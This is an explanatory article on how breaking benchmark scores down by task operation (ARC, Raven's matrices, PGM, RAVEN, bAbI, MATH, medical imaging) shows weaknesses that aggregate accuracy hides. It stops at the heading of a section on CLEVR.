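# Breaking Down Benchmark Scores by the Operations Each Task Requires

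## What is a task primitive, and what does it mean to break a score down by one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or puzzles that researchers use to test and compare AI systems. Each separately scored question or puzzle is an item. Developers and leaderboards usually publish an aggregate score, a single number for the whole benchmark, which in most cases is the share of items the system answered correctly. A score of 70% on a thousand items means the system answered 700 correctly, but a reader can't tell from the score which 700 they were.

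A task primitive, or operation, is a basic step that solving an item requires, such as counting objects, ordering them by size, reflecting a shape, or testing whether one thing lies inside another. Items with the same operation label form a category, and a breakdown gives the accuracy for each category, either alongside the aggregate score or in place of it. Suppose 40 items in a 100-item benchmark require counting and the other 60 require reflection. A system that solves 10 counting items and 54 reflection items has an aggregate score of 64%. Its breakdown is 25% for counting and 90% for reflection.

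Psychologists analysed human intelligence tests in a similar way as early as 1990, using the abstract figure puzzles known as Raven's matrices. Developers of language software have had a similar method, CheckList, since 2020. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes how CheckList replaces one overall measure with separate tests for separate capabilities.

### The ARC format, and one puzzle worked through

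Much of the evidence on breakdowns by operation comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, now calls the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1 and has added a harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle, or task, consists of demonstration pairs and one or more test inputs. A demonstration pair is an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to the test inputs. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a task has at least two demonstration pairs and typically three, a grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. The puzzles require no knowledge of language or facts about the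 world, only notions that small children already have, such as what an object is and how to count a few of them.

The task with the identifier 0520fde7 is small enough to follow on paper. geometor's *005 • History*, a log of one program's attempt at it, contains the grids as numbers. Here 0 is an empty cell, 1 is blue, 2 is red and 5 is grey. The first of the three demonstration pairs and the test input look like this:

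```
Demonstration input     Output        Test input

1 0 0 5 0 1 0           0 0 0         1 0 1 5 1 0 1
0 1 0 5 1 1 1           0 2 0         0 1 0 5 1 0 1
1 0 0 5 0 0 0           0 0 0         1 0 1 5 0 1 0
```

A grey column separates two panels of three by three cells. In the demonstration, the only position that is blue in both panels is the centre, and the centre is the only red cell in the output. The other two pairs follow the same rule: the output marks the cells that both panels fill. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, a paper on a small reasoning model of that name, use this task to introduce ARC, and they point out that nothing in the input names intersection, alignment or the meaning of the output colour. The solver has to supply all of it. Written out as operations, the rule is:

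1. Split the input at the grey column into a left and a right panel, and drop the column.
2. Align the panels, so that every cell on the left has a partner in the same position on the right.
3. Intersect them, keeping a position only if both partners are blue.
4. Recolour the cells that remain from blue to red.

On the test input, the top rows of the two panels are identical, with both corners blue. In the middle and bottom rows, every cell that is blue in one panel is empty in the other. Only the two top corners are blue in both panels, so the right answer is a three-by-three grid with those corners red and the other cells empty. A solver who took the union of the panels instead of their intersection would fill eight of the nine cells, while one who forgot to recolour would fill the right two cells but leave them blue.

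Both of those answers score zero because ARC counts only exact matches. The solver must choose the output's height and width and get every cell right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* mentions that some teams also track the percentage of correct cells, but that percentage is a poor substitute. In the worked task, a solver that submits an empty three-by-three grid gets seven of nine cells right, or 78%, without intersecting anything.

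ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)* documents a task file with one field for the demonstration pairs and one for the test pairs, but none for the operations the task requires. Scores for single tasks are easier to find. ARC Prize publishes them for the models it tests, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI* database arranges the released attempts as responses to 526 items. Anyone who wants to break the scores down by operation therefore has to find or make the operation labels.

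### Other ways to sort the same items

Knowledge tests commonly group their questions by subject, such as algebra or law, which is different from grouping them by operation. An algebra problem and a question about a filing deadline may both depend on counting, while two algebra problems may have no step in common.

Tasks are also commonly grouped by difficulty. Chollet and colleagues describe the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 as easy and the 400 public evaluation tasks as hard, so 0520fde7, a training task, counts as easy. Such a label reflects how well test-takers do, or how well a designer expects them to do. It doesn't show why a task is hard, since two tasks can be equally hard for unrelated reasons.

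An item also has surface features, which are properties that are not part of its rule. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, report several for the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. For instance, the median input has 361 cells, and the output has the same shape as the input in 69.8% of pairs. The inputs of 0520fde7 have 21 cells, and its outputs are smaller. One could enlarge both panels to ten by ten without changing the rule. A large grid may still cause a model to fail, so surface features can affect accuracy within a category, and an analyst has to separate them from the operation.

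Researchers can also classify wrong answers. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) took incorrect ARC answers from a study of more than 1,700 people and searched for short programs that would produce exactly the same wrong grids. They found one for about half of the attempts. In 20.9% of the attempts they could reproduce, the program was a partial match, meaning that it fitted some of the demonstration pairs but not others. One such program picked the rightmost object instead of the least common one, which worked for the first two pairs but not the third. In another 1.7%, the program was an alternative rule, meaning that it fitted every demonstration pair but gave a different output from the correct rule on the test grid. These labels describe answers, so they exist only after somebody has got an item wrong, whereas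 an analyst can assign an operation label to the item itself before any model has seen it.

Beger and colleagues keep the rule of an ARC task but change what the solver has to do with it. For example, the solver may have to write the rule as a program, judge whether new input-output pairs obey it, repair a pair that breaks it, or run it backwards. Scores on these exercises reflect how flexibly a system can use a rule, regardless of which operations the rule contains.

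### Why a primitive depends on a vocabulary

Someone else would have written a different list of steps for 0520fde7, though these four seem natural. The word "primitive" comes from programming. Some ARC solvers search for a short program that turns the demonstration inputs into their outputs, and they build it from a set of ready-made functions. This set is called a domain-specific language, and each function in it is a primitive.

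Ouellette (2024), in *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI*, built a solver with a stock of this kind, including functions that keep the left half of a grid, keep the right half, combine two grids by a cell-by-cell AND, and set all filled cells to a given colour. These four solve 0520fde7 if the half-grid functions leave out the middle column. (Ouellette works through a nearly identical puzzle that uses OR instead of AND.) This program also has four steps, but they are not the same four as in the list above. Splitting takes two functions, and there is no separate alignment step because the AND function already takes two grids of the same shape and compares them position by position.

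Nguyen and Trinh generate ARC-style puzzles from a language that divides the work in yet another way. One family of its rules combines two framed panels using a truth table of four bits, which specify whether an output cell is filled when neither panel is filled at that position, when only the left one is, when only the right one is, and when both are. Intersection is 0001 and union is 0111. (The demonstration pair printed above includes all four cases, so it would be enough to determine the table.) A breakdown using this vocabulary would pool intersection and union puzzles into one accuracy figure, because they need the same operation with different settings. They need two different primitives in Ouellette's vocabulary, so a breakdown using that one would report two figures, which might be far apart.

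*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a coarser vocabulary. It sorts ARC tasks into six kinds of reasoning: object-centric, geometric, relational and spatial, numerical, pattern completion, and compositional. It counts alignment as relational and a rule that applies several steps in sequence as compositional, so 0520fde7 could plausibly go under either.

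The number of steps in a puzzle depends on the language used to describe them. In Ouellette's example, three successive rotations by 90 degrees are one step in any language that has a function for 270 degrees. Successive versions of Ouellette's own language had 74, 89 and 98 primitives. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) uses a language with 91 functions, of which 24% work on single cells, 27% on the rectangles that enclose objects, and 49% on objects and the relations between them. The language's designers had first drafted two smaller languages by hand, but neither could express enough of the training tasks. They then had a language model name the one to three most salient concepts in each of 1,000 tasks, and added functions for the concepts that covered the most tasks. DreamCoder, an earlier system, creates a new primitive when the same sequence of steps keeps turning up in solutions.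 Ouellette preferred to set the level of detail by hand, partly because there are so few ARC tasks to learn from, but still judged the result too high-level and specific.

These choices are decisions about what to treat as basic, not discoveries about the puzzles. People made most of them to solve or generate tasks rather than to diagnose mistakes. Even with a fixed vocabulary, the same rule can be written in more than one way. Nguyen and Trinh generated 89,600 candidate programs, no two of them written alike, and discarded 5,705 because they behaved exactly like others on a fixed set of trial grids. LeGris and colleagues found a median of two different programs for each wrong answer they could reproduce, and they caution that such a program does not by itself describe how a person or a machine arrived at the rule.

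The same caution applies to operation labels. A neural network might solve 0520fde7 without doing anything like splitting or aligning. "This model is bad at intersection" means only that the model's accuracy was low on items whose rule, as someone wrote it in a particular vocabulary, includes an intersection.

### How ARC answers become a score

The same answers can also yield quite different percentages under different scoring rules. The official ARC-AGI-2 rules allow a test-taker two attempts at each test input. This is partly because some tasks are ambiguous by design, according to ARC Prize's launch announcement, as quoted in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Accepting either of two attempts is called pass@2, and scoring a single attempt is called pass@1.

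Suppose a task has three test grids, and a solver gets grid A right on the first attempt, grid B on the second, and grid C not at all. Test-input accuracy is the share of test grids answered exactly right, so here it is one third under pass@1 and two thirds under pass@2. Strict task accuracy is the share of tasks for which every test grid is right. Because the solver misses grid C, this task doesn't count as correct under either pass@1 or pass@2.

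Now add another task, which has only one test grid, and let the solver get it right. Under pass@2 there are at least three ways to state the result:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Test-input accuracy | 3 of 4 grids | 75% |
| Mean over tasks of the share of grids right | (2/3 + 1) ÷ 2 | 83% |
| Strict task accuracy | 1 of 2 tasks | 50% |

Work on ARC uses all three rules. ARC Prize counts an ARC-AGI-2 task as solved only if the solver gets every test input right. Nguyen and Trinh, however, give the benchmark's score as the mean over tasks of the fraction of test inputs answered correctly. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) also reports that mean, separately from accuracy on individual test grids. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page describes the final score as an average across all test outputs.

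Grid and task accuracy differ little when most tasks have a single test grid. Engdahl and colleagues ran their model on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, which has 419 test grids in 400 tasks, and under pass@2 it solved 31.0% of the grids and 29.5% of the tasks. On ConceptARC, a collection of 160 ARC-style tasks grouped by concept, with three test grids each, it solved 77.9% of the grids but only 59.4% of the tasks. If its errors had been independent across grids, it would have solved about 47% of the tasks (0.779 cubed), so the errors must have clustered in particular tasks, as one would expect if the model had missed some rules altogether. Counting only the first attempt lowers strict task accuracy to 45.6%, so the scoring method alone can change the model's ConceptARC score by more than 30 percentage points.

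## How can an average hide a failure?

An aggregate score is a weighted average of the accuracies in the separate categories. Suppose a benchmark has N items, each in exactly one category, and category k contains n_k of them. If a model's accuracy in category k is a_k, its aggregate score S is

```
S = w_1·a_1 + w_2·a_2 + ... + w_K·a_K,   where w_k = n_k / N
```

The weight w_k is the category's share of the items. A benchmark's designers set these weights when they collect more items of one kind than of another, even if they never think about weights.

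To take an invented example, half the items in a set of grid puzzles require recolouring, 30% require moving an object, and 20% require counting. Two models attempt the whole set:

| | Share of items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Moving | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Counting | 20% | 5% | 70% |
| Aggregate score | | 70% | 70% |
| Score with equal weights | | 58.3% | 70% |

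Model A gets 45 points from recolouring, 24 from moving and 1 from counting. It can barely count, yet it ties with a model that has no such weakness.

Real models also tie in this way. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. Two of them, OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven answers. OpenBuddy was better on questions about the order of adjectives, while Smaug was better on logical deductions about three objects. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) compares Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose overall accuracies differed by only 0.4%. Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than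 the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common such ties are. If one general ability accounts for most differences between models, as some researchers argue, profiles as lopsided as model A's will be rare.

A category's accuracy is also an average. In one BIG-Bench Hard task, models pick the humorous edit of a name. Two variants of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 of the 250 items right, but Luo and colleagues found that one variant led by about 30 percentage points when the correct option was A, and the other led by about 35 when it was C.

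### What the weights do to a ranking

In the invented example, model A's lead over model B in percentage points is 20 times the share of recolouring, plus 10 times the share of moving, minus 65 times the share of counting. With the shares in the table, this comes to 10 + 3 − 13 = 0, so the models tie. Changing the shares can make either model win, even if the models themselves stay the same. If the designers replace half the counting items with recolouring items, A wins by 78.5% to 70%. If they raise counting to 30% at the expense of recolouring, A falls to 61.5% and loses.

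Weighting every task equally is also a choice. BIG-bench, the parent collection of BIG-Bench Hard, has more than 200 tasks, and its leaderboard averages across them. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, point out that a task on understanding sports therefore counts as much as one on causal reasoning. There may be good reasons for this, but people who publish averages seldom explain them.

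A category's weight also limits how much it can change the total score. If counting made up 2% of the items, a model that went from solving none of the counting items to all of them would gain two points. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* classes 45 of that coding benchmark's 500 tasks as hard, meaning the fix takes more than an hour. A system that solves none of the 45 can still score 91%. OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark, as it explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, but the same arithmetic applies to any benchmark with few hard items.

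Gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose model B's developers retrain it, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 90% on recolouring but falls from 70% to 20% on counting. Recolouring adds 10 points to the total and counting takes 10 away, so the score stays at 70%. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect from training that targets one kind of social bias in language models. The pooled results showed no harm to other attributes, but separating ambiguous contexts from the rest revealed significant losses for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

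### When the better model gets the lower score

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* describes its result as an instance of Simpson's paradox, a term people often use for anything an average conceals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. For benchmarks, the startling case is a complete reversal, where one model is better in every category but has the lower total. This can't happen on a fixed set of items, although cancellation like model B's can.

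Here are two more invented models, which took different sets of 100 items:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | 36 of 40 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Counting | 18 of 60 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Total | 54 of 100 (54%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Model C is better at both operations and loses by 18 points, because most of its items were counting items, which both models find hard. Let c_k and d_k be the two models' accuracies in category k, and let w_k and v_k be the category's share of the items that C and D took. The gap between the totals then splits into two parts:

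```
S_C − S_D  =  Σ w_k·(c_k − d_k)   +   Σ (w_k − v_k)·d_k
              C's lead by category     difference in mix
```

C's lead contributes 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 points. The difference in mix contributes (0.4 − 0.8) × 85 + (0.6 − 0.2) × 20 = −26 points, for a total of −18. If both models take the same items with the same weights, w_k equals v_k in every category and the mix term is zero. The total is then a weighted average of C's leads, which can't be negative because every lead is positive.

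Unequal mixes make a reversal possible but not inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest of its component rates. If C's lowest category score were above D's highest, no mix of items could put D ahead. The entry also describes a real reversal from the early months of Covid-19. The share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. The two countries' cases had different age mixes, much as models C and D had different mixes of puzzles.

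AI developers sometimes score models on different items. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Epoch AI, a research group, uses 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Omissions of this size have a limited effect, but they can reorder models that are a point or two apart. A system that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%, and its score on all 500 would be between 71.6% and 76.2%.

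Refusals can distort a comparison much more. Suppose model A refuses to answer the counting items and the evaluator drops unanswered items from the calculation. A's score rises from 70% to 86%, because A answered 69 of the remaining 80 items correctly. Adaptive tests also give test-takers different mixes of items, because those who are doing well get harder ones. Raw percentages from these tests are not comparable, so a fair comparison has to account for item difficulty.

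The rule against reversals on identical items holds for accuracy and other plain averages, but not for every measure. A common measure for systems that assign each case a score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The two cases may come from different categories, so AUROC also depends on comparisons between categories. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, tested 35 methods for judging how uncertain a language model is, using 11,019 answers to questions from four tasks. They found 66 comparisons in which one method beat another within all four tasks but lost to it when both were tested on the same mixture of those tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared when they adjusted each method's scores to have the same distribution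 in every task.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

All this assumes that somebody knows which category each item belongs to. A medical imaging dataset might label an X-ray as showing a fracture without recording the type of fracture. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets within such a class. They looked for these subsets in three ways: a radiologist labelled subsets in advance, a radiologist searched a model's errors for patterns, and an algorithm grouped similar images. Across their datasets, they found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

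The labels made in advance revealed a modest problem in a model for detecting hip fractures. The model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the model could have missed every one of them and still caught as many as 94% of all fractures.

The team also searched through the errors a standard model for reading chest X-rays made on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. It hid the model's poor performance on untreated cases, which can be life-threatening.

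Automatic grouping partly recovered this split. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the group with few errors, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. The same method failed to separate the relevant subsets in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

In the final version of their paper, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) added an experiment on everyday photographs. They trained a model to recognise broad classes, such as marine mammals, each containing five equally common kinds. When they removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 points, from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals fell by only 4 points. By the weighted-average formula, the dolphins account for about 2.8 of those 4 points. To check whether the differences between kinds might be due to chance, the team shuffled the labels within each broad class. The variance in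 accuracy between kinds shrank by 66% on average, so most of the original variation reflected real differences.

A good average doesn't always hide a weak subgroup. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial model on 2,557 chest X-ray studies. They found no meaningful loss of performance in any subgroup they examined, including studies with and without a chest drain. In 2025, however, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reported that mammography models were more likely to miss abnormalities that involve distorted tissue, even after the analysis accounted for breast density, race and age.

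### The spread of topics in the MATH benchmark

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a breakdown of a language model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Overall accuracy was 54%, but accuracy by topic ranged from 27% to 74%. The numbers come from Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), who were testing a way of writing prompts in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*. They gave GPT-4-0613, a model from 2023, a few solved examples before each problem and varied how they chose the examples. The columns below show the model's accuracy, in per cent, with complex examples, examples from the same topic, and examples that use the same skill.

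| Topic | Complex | Same topic | Same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-algebra | 71.6 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Algebra | 70.8 | 67.9 | 73.1 |
| Probability | 53.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| Number theory | 49.6 | 47.0 | 51.1 |
| Geometry | 36.5 | 39.5 | 41.8 |
| Precalculus | 26.7 | 31.1 | 33.7 |
| Intermediate algebra | 23.4 | 24.1 | 27.0 |
| Total | 50.3 | 50.3 | 53.9 |

The often-quoted range comes from the same-skill column, so it describes the model with the best of these prompts. Weighting the seven topics equally would lower that column's total from 53.9% to 51.3%.

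The columns for complex and same-topic examples have nearly the same total, but switching from complex to same-topic examples lowered accuracy in algebra by 2.9 points and raised it in precalculus by 4.4. Differences this small may be partly due to chance. Same-skill examples beat same-topic ones in every row, by 2.3 to 5.2 points, so the 3.6-point rise in the total is a fair summary.

These are topics, however, not operations, so an accuracy of 27% in intermediate algebra doesn't show which step went wrong.

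### The case for publishing more than the total

Burnell and colleagues argue that an aggregate score is a poor guide to how a system will perform in a particular situation, which people need to predict when deciding where it is safe to use. One system they cite classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would raise its accuracy sharply without any improvement in the system. They therefore recommend breaking scores down by features that researchers know or suspect affect performance, either beside the aggregate or in place of it.

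They also complain that outsiders can rarely make such breakdowns themselves, because developers don't release the result for each item. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. Releasing item-by-item results may be the easiest of their proposals to adopt. Labelling items takes work and expertise, but others can do it later once the results are published.

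Burnell and colleagues accept that aggregates are convenient for quick comparisons and that breakdowns have drawbacks. Small slices of data can produce accidental patterns, so they advise choosing the features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons. They think more analysis is worthwhile when a failure would be more serious. Medicine often warrants a great deal of analysis, and *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, calls for routinely reporting results by subgroup, with confidence intervals.

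Bohacek and colleagues make the same case for language models and add a concern about coverage. They used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, or concepts, each with a short description, and checked which ones appeared in a suite of ten benchmarks. They found that 314 concepts, about 1% of them, were missing, including some from law. A missing concept has a weight of zero, so a model's failure on it affects neither the total score nor any breakdown of the existing items. Burnell and colleagues recommend designing benchmarks to test specific capabilities and to vary the important features systematically, since a large dataset split at random isn't guaranteed to cover every capability.

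## How are puzzles labelled when they are built from known operations?

One way to follow this advice is to choose the operation first and then make an item that requires it. If a program draws one, two and three squares in a row because its designer set it to use a progression, it can store the label "progression" with the drawing, so nobody has to work out afterwards which operation the item requires. The designers of two such programs took most of their operations from a study of a hand-drawn test.

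### The five rules in Raven's matrices

Most problems in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test from the 1930s, show a three-by-three matrix of simple drawings with the bottom right one missing. The test-taker picks the missing drawing from up to eight options. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, studied a version for adults of higher ability. They found that five rules, alone or in combination, account for almost all of its problems:

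| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A property stays the same, but differs from row to row | Lines are vertical in the top row and horizontal in the middle row |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | A size, position or number changes in steps | One, two, then three black squares |
| Figure addition or subtraction | Two drawings combine to give the third, or one is taken away from another | A vertical line and a horizontal line give a cross |
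| Distribution of three values | Each row has the same three values, in any order | A diamond, a triangle and a square |
| Distribution of two values | A value appears in two drawings and is missing from the third | A vertical line in the first and third drawings only |

One easy problem combines three rules. Each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, and each row also has one dark, one striped and one clear line. The lines within a row all have the same direction. The bottom row has slanted lines and already includes a triangle, a diamond, a striped line and a clear line, so the missing drawing is a square with a dark, slanted line. Two of the wrong options contain a square with the wrong line, and a test-taker who found only the shape rule might choose either. A wrong answer can thus suggest which rule someone missed.

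Carpenter and her colleagues gave 34 problems to 12 students, who talked aloud as they worked, and 40 problems to another 22 students. These are some of the error rates, in per cent:

| Rules in the problem, apart from constants | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One progression | 6 | 9 |
| One addition or subtraction | 17 | 13 |
| One distribution of three | 29 | 25 |
| Two distributions of three | 29 | 21 |
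| Three distributions of three | 66 | 77 |

Errors averaged 16% on problems with one rule and 59% on problems with three or four. In the first group of students, the number of rules alone accounted for 57% of the variance in error rates between problems. Carpenter and colleagues think the difficulty lies in keeping track of the rules already found and what remains unexplained. In about half the errors on problems with several rules, the students never mentioned at least one of the rules or attributes. The team also taught 45 students to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, using a method that requires holding a stack of subgoals in mind. Errors on this puzzle and errors on Raven's test had a correlation of 0.77.

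Problems further down the table differ in more than the number of rules. Adding a second distribution of three made no difference, and the jump came with the third. In at least some of those three-rule problems, it is unclear which figures belong together, for example whether a shaded square corresponds to an unshaded square or to a shaded triangle. On problems with this ambiguity, 74% of the errors occurred when people matched the figures wrongly or found no match. Raven hadn't designed the test to separate the difficulty of matching figures from the difficulty of handling more rules.

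The labels were not always certain either. If the arrows in a row point to twelve, four and eight o'clock, the rule could be a distribution of three values or a progression in which the arrow turns 120 degrees each time. In such cases the team used the rule that the highest scorers mentioned most often. Two of the 34 problems fitted none of the five rules.

### Matrices made by a program

Most matrix problems for human testing were drawn by hand. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023) explains that automatically generated problems are useful for large or repeated tests, and that they made it realistic to study deep learning on this kind of puzzle. The resulting benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. The scores below for PGM, RAVEN, bAbI and CLEVR come mostly from small networks, each trained for a single test between 2015 and 2019,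 so they don't show what current models can do.

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, introduced Procedurally Generated Matrices, or PGM, with 1.2 million training problems and 200,000 test problems. Each problem begins as a set of one to four triples, and each triple names a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. The program then works in four steps:

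1. Pick the triples, for example [progression, shape, number].
2. Choose values that obey them, such as one, two and three shapes.
3. Set the remaining attributes, either by keeping them constant or by varying them at random as a distraction, without creating another rule by accident.
4. Draw the panels.

PGM has five relations. Progression works as in Raven's test, and "consistent union" is close to a distribution of three values. In the other three, the third panel contains what is in either of the first two panels (OR), in both (AND), or in exactly one (XOR). Only 29 triples are possible, because some combinations, such as a progression of line types, make no sense.

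The best model, a network called WReN that compares panels in pairs, solved 62.6% of the test problems, while guessing would solve 12.5%. For problems with a single triple, the table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of WReN and of a "blind" network that saw the eight options but not the matrix.

| Relation | WReN | Blind network | WReN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 64.7 | 30.1 | 34.6 |
| AND | 63.2 | 17.2 | 46.0 |
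| Consistent union | 60.1 | 28.0 | 32.1 |
| Progression | 55.4 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| XOR | 53.2 | 20.2 | 33.0 |

WReN scored 11.5 points higher on OR than on XOR, and the blind network scored 9.9 points higher. Part of WReN's apparent strength at OR may therefore come from answers that are easier to guess.

Sorting the same problems by attribute gives a much wider spread, from 80.1% for number to 26.4% for size. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble detecting small differences in size. If so, its low score on size had little to do with the five relations. The relation scores also cover different mixes of attributes, because the program never applies AND, OR or XOR to number, or progression or consistent union to position.

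Known labels also let designers withhold an operation during training. When the training problems contained no rule about the colour of shapes, WReN solved 59.1% of new problems like those it had trained on, but only 12.5% of problems with such a rule, the same as random guessing. The training problems did include the same relations applied to other attributes, as well as rules about the colour of lines.

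Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) stayed closer to the human test in *RAVEN*. Its 70,000 problems use four rule types: constant, progression, arithmetic and distribution of three. *RAVEN* treats a distribution of two as a distribution of three in which one value is empty. Carpenter and her colleagues had pointed out that a distribution of two can also be described as an addition in which two copies cancel out, which is PGM's XOR. The same matrix could count as XOR in one benchmark and as distribution of three in the other, so even built-in labels depend on the rule names a benchmark uses.

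RAVEN problems contain 6.29 rules on average, compared with 1.37 in PGM, because every attribute follows a rule, even if that rule is "constant". The rules in each problem are labelled, but the main results are broken down by layout. The best network solved 59.6% of problems overall and 58.1% of those with a single centred object in each panel. Students solved 84.4% overall and 95.5% of the single-object problems. A simple search program solved every problem when given the rules and a symbolic description of each panel.

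The way RAVEN's wrong answers are made opens a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues changed one attribute of the right answer to make each wrong one, partly so that solvers would have to notice small differences. Take a smaller invented set of four options:

- large black square
- large black circle
- large grey square
- small black square

Three of the four options are large, three are black and three are square. Only the first is all three, so the others must derive from it. RAVEN has eight options, but the same reasoning applies. The right answer differs from every other option in one attribute, while two wrong answers usually differ from each other in two. A network could therefore learn to pick the option most similar to the rest without using the rules. Its score would then not measure its ability to apply progression or arithmetic, even though the puzzles were correctly labelled with those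 rules.

A later variant, I-RAVEN, generates its answer sets differently. The system in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) reached 87.7% on RAVEN, above the students' score, and 88.1% on I-RAVEN. The similar results suggest that it didn't depend on the shortcut.

### Twenty question types in bAbI

Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) had already applied the idea to language in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. Their bAbI benchmark has 20 question types, including counting, negation, path finding and reasoning about size. It follows the way programmers test software, with many small checks that each cover one behaviour, so that a failed check shows where to look.

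A program simulates a small world in which characters walk around and handle objects, and it turns their actions into sentences. For each question type, the designers limit which actions can occur. The simplest type needs only "go". Another adds "get" and "drop", so a solver has to combine two facts. For example, if John is in the playground and picks up the football, the football is in the playground. The program can compute the answer because it tracks where everything is.

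The best version of the team's memory network, which stores the sentences of a story and looks up relevant ones, averaged 93% over the 20 types. It got 100% on more than half of them but only 65% on positional reasoning and 36% on path finding. This version was the product of several changes, and one of them shows that a category's name can be a poor guide to the cause of failure. The change was to replace a linear function for matching questions, facts and answers with a nonlinear one. Accuracy is in per cent:

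| Question type | Example | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | John went to the hallway. Is John in the playground? | 52 | 100 |
| Simple negation | Fred is no longer in the office. Is Fred in the office? | 71 | 100 |
| Indefinite knowledge | John is in the classroom or the playground. Is John in the classroom? | 57 | 97 |

According to Weston and colleagues, the linear function couldn't relate a question, a fact and a yes/no answer all at once. This one defect lowered scores in three categories, including negation, even though the designers had tried to make the types independent. Someone who read only the linear column might therefore conclude that the network was bad at negation. Positional and size reasoning also require yes/no answers, but they reached only 57% and 54% with the nonlinear function, so something else must have been wrong there.

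bAbI has a vocabulary of 150 words and typically four characters, six places and three objects. The team intended it to be used alongside real text. They argued that a system that fails one of the 20 task types will probably fail real tasks that need the same reasoning, but they didn't claim that passing all 20 shows that a system understands language.

### A program for every question in CLEVR

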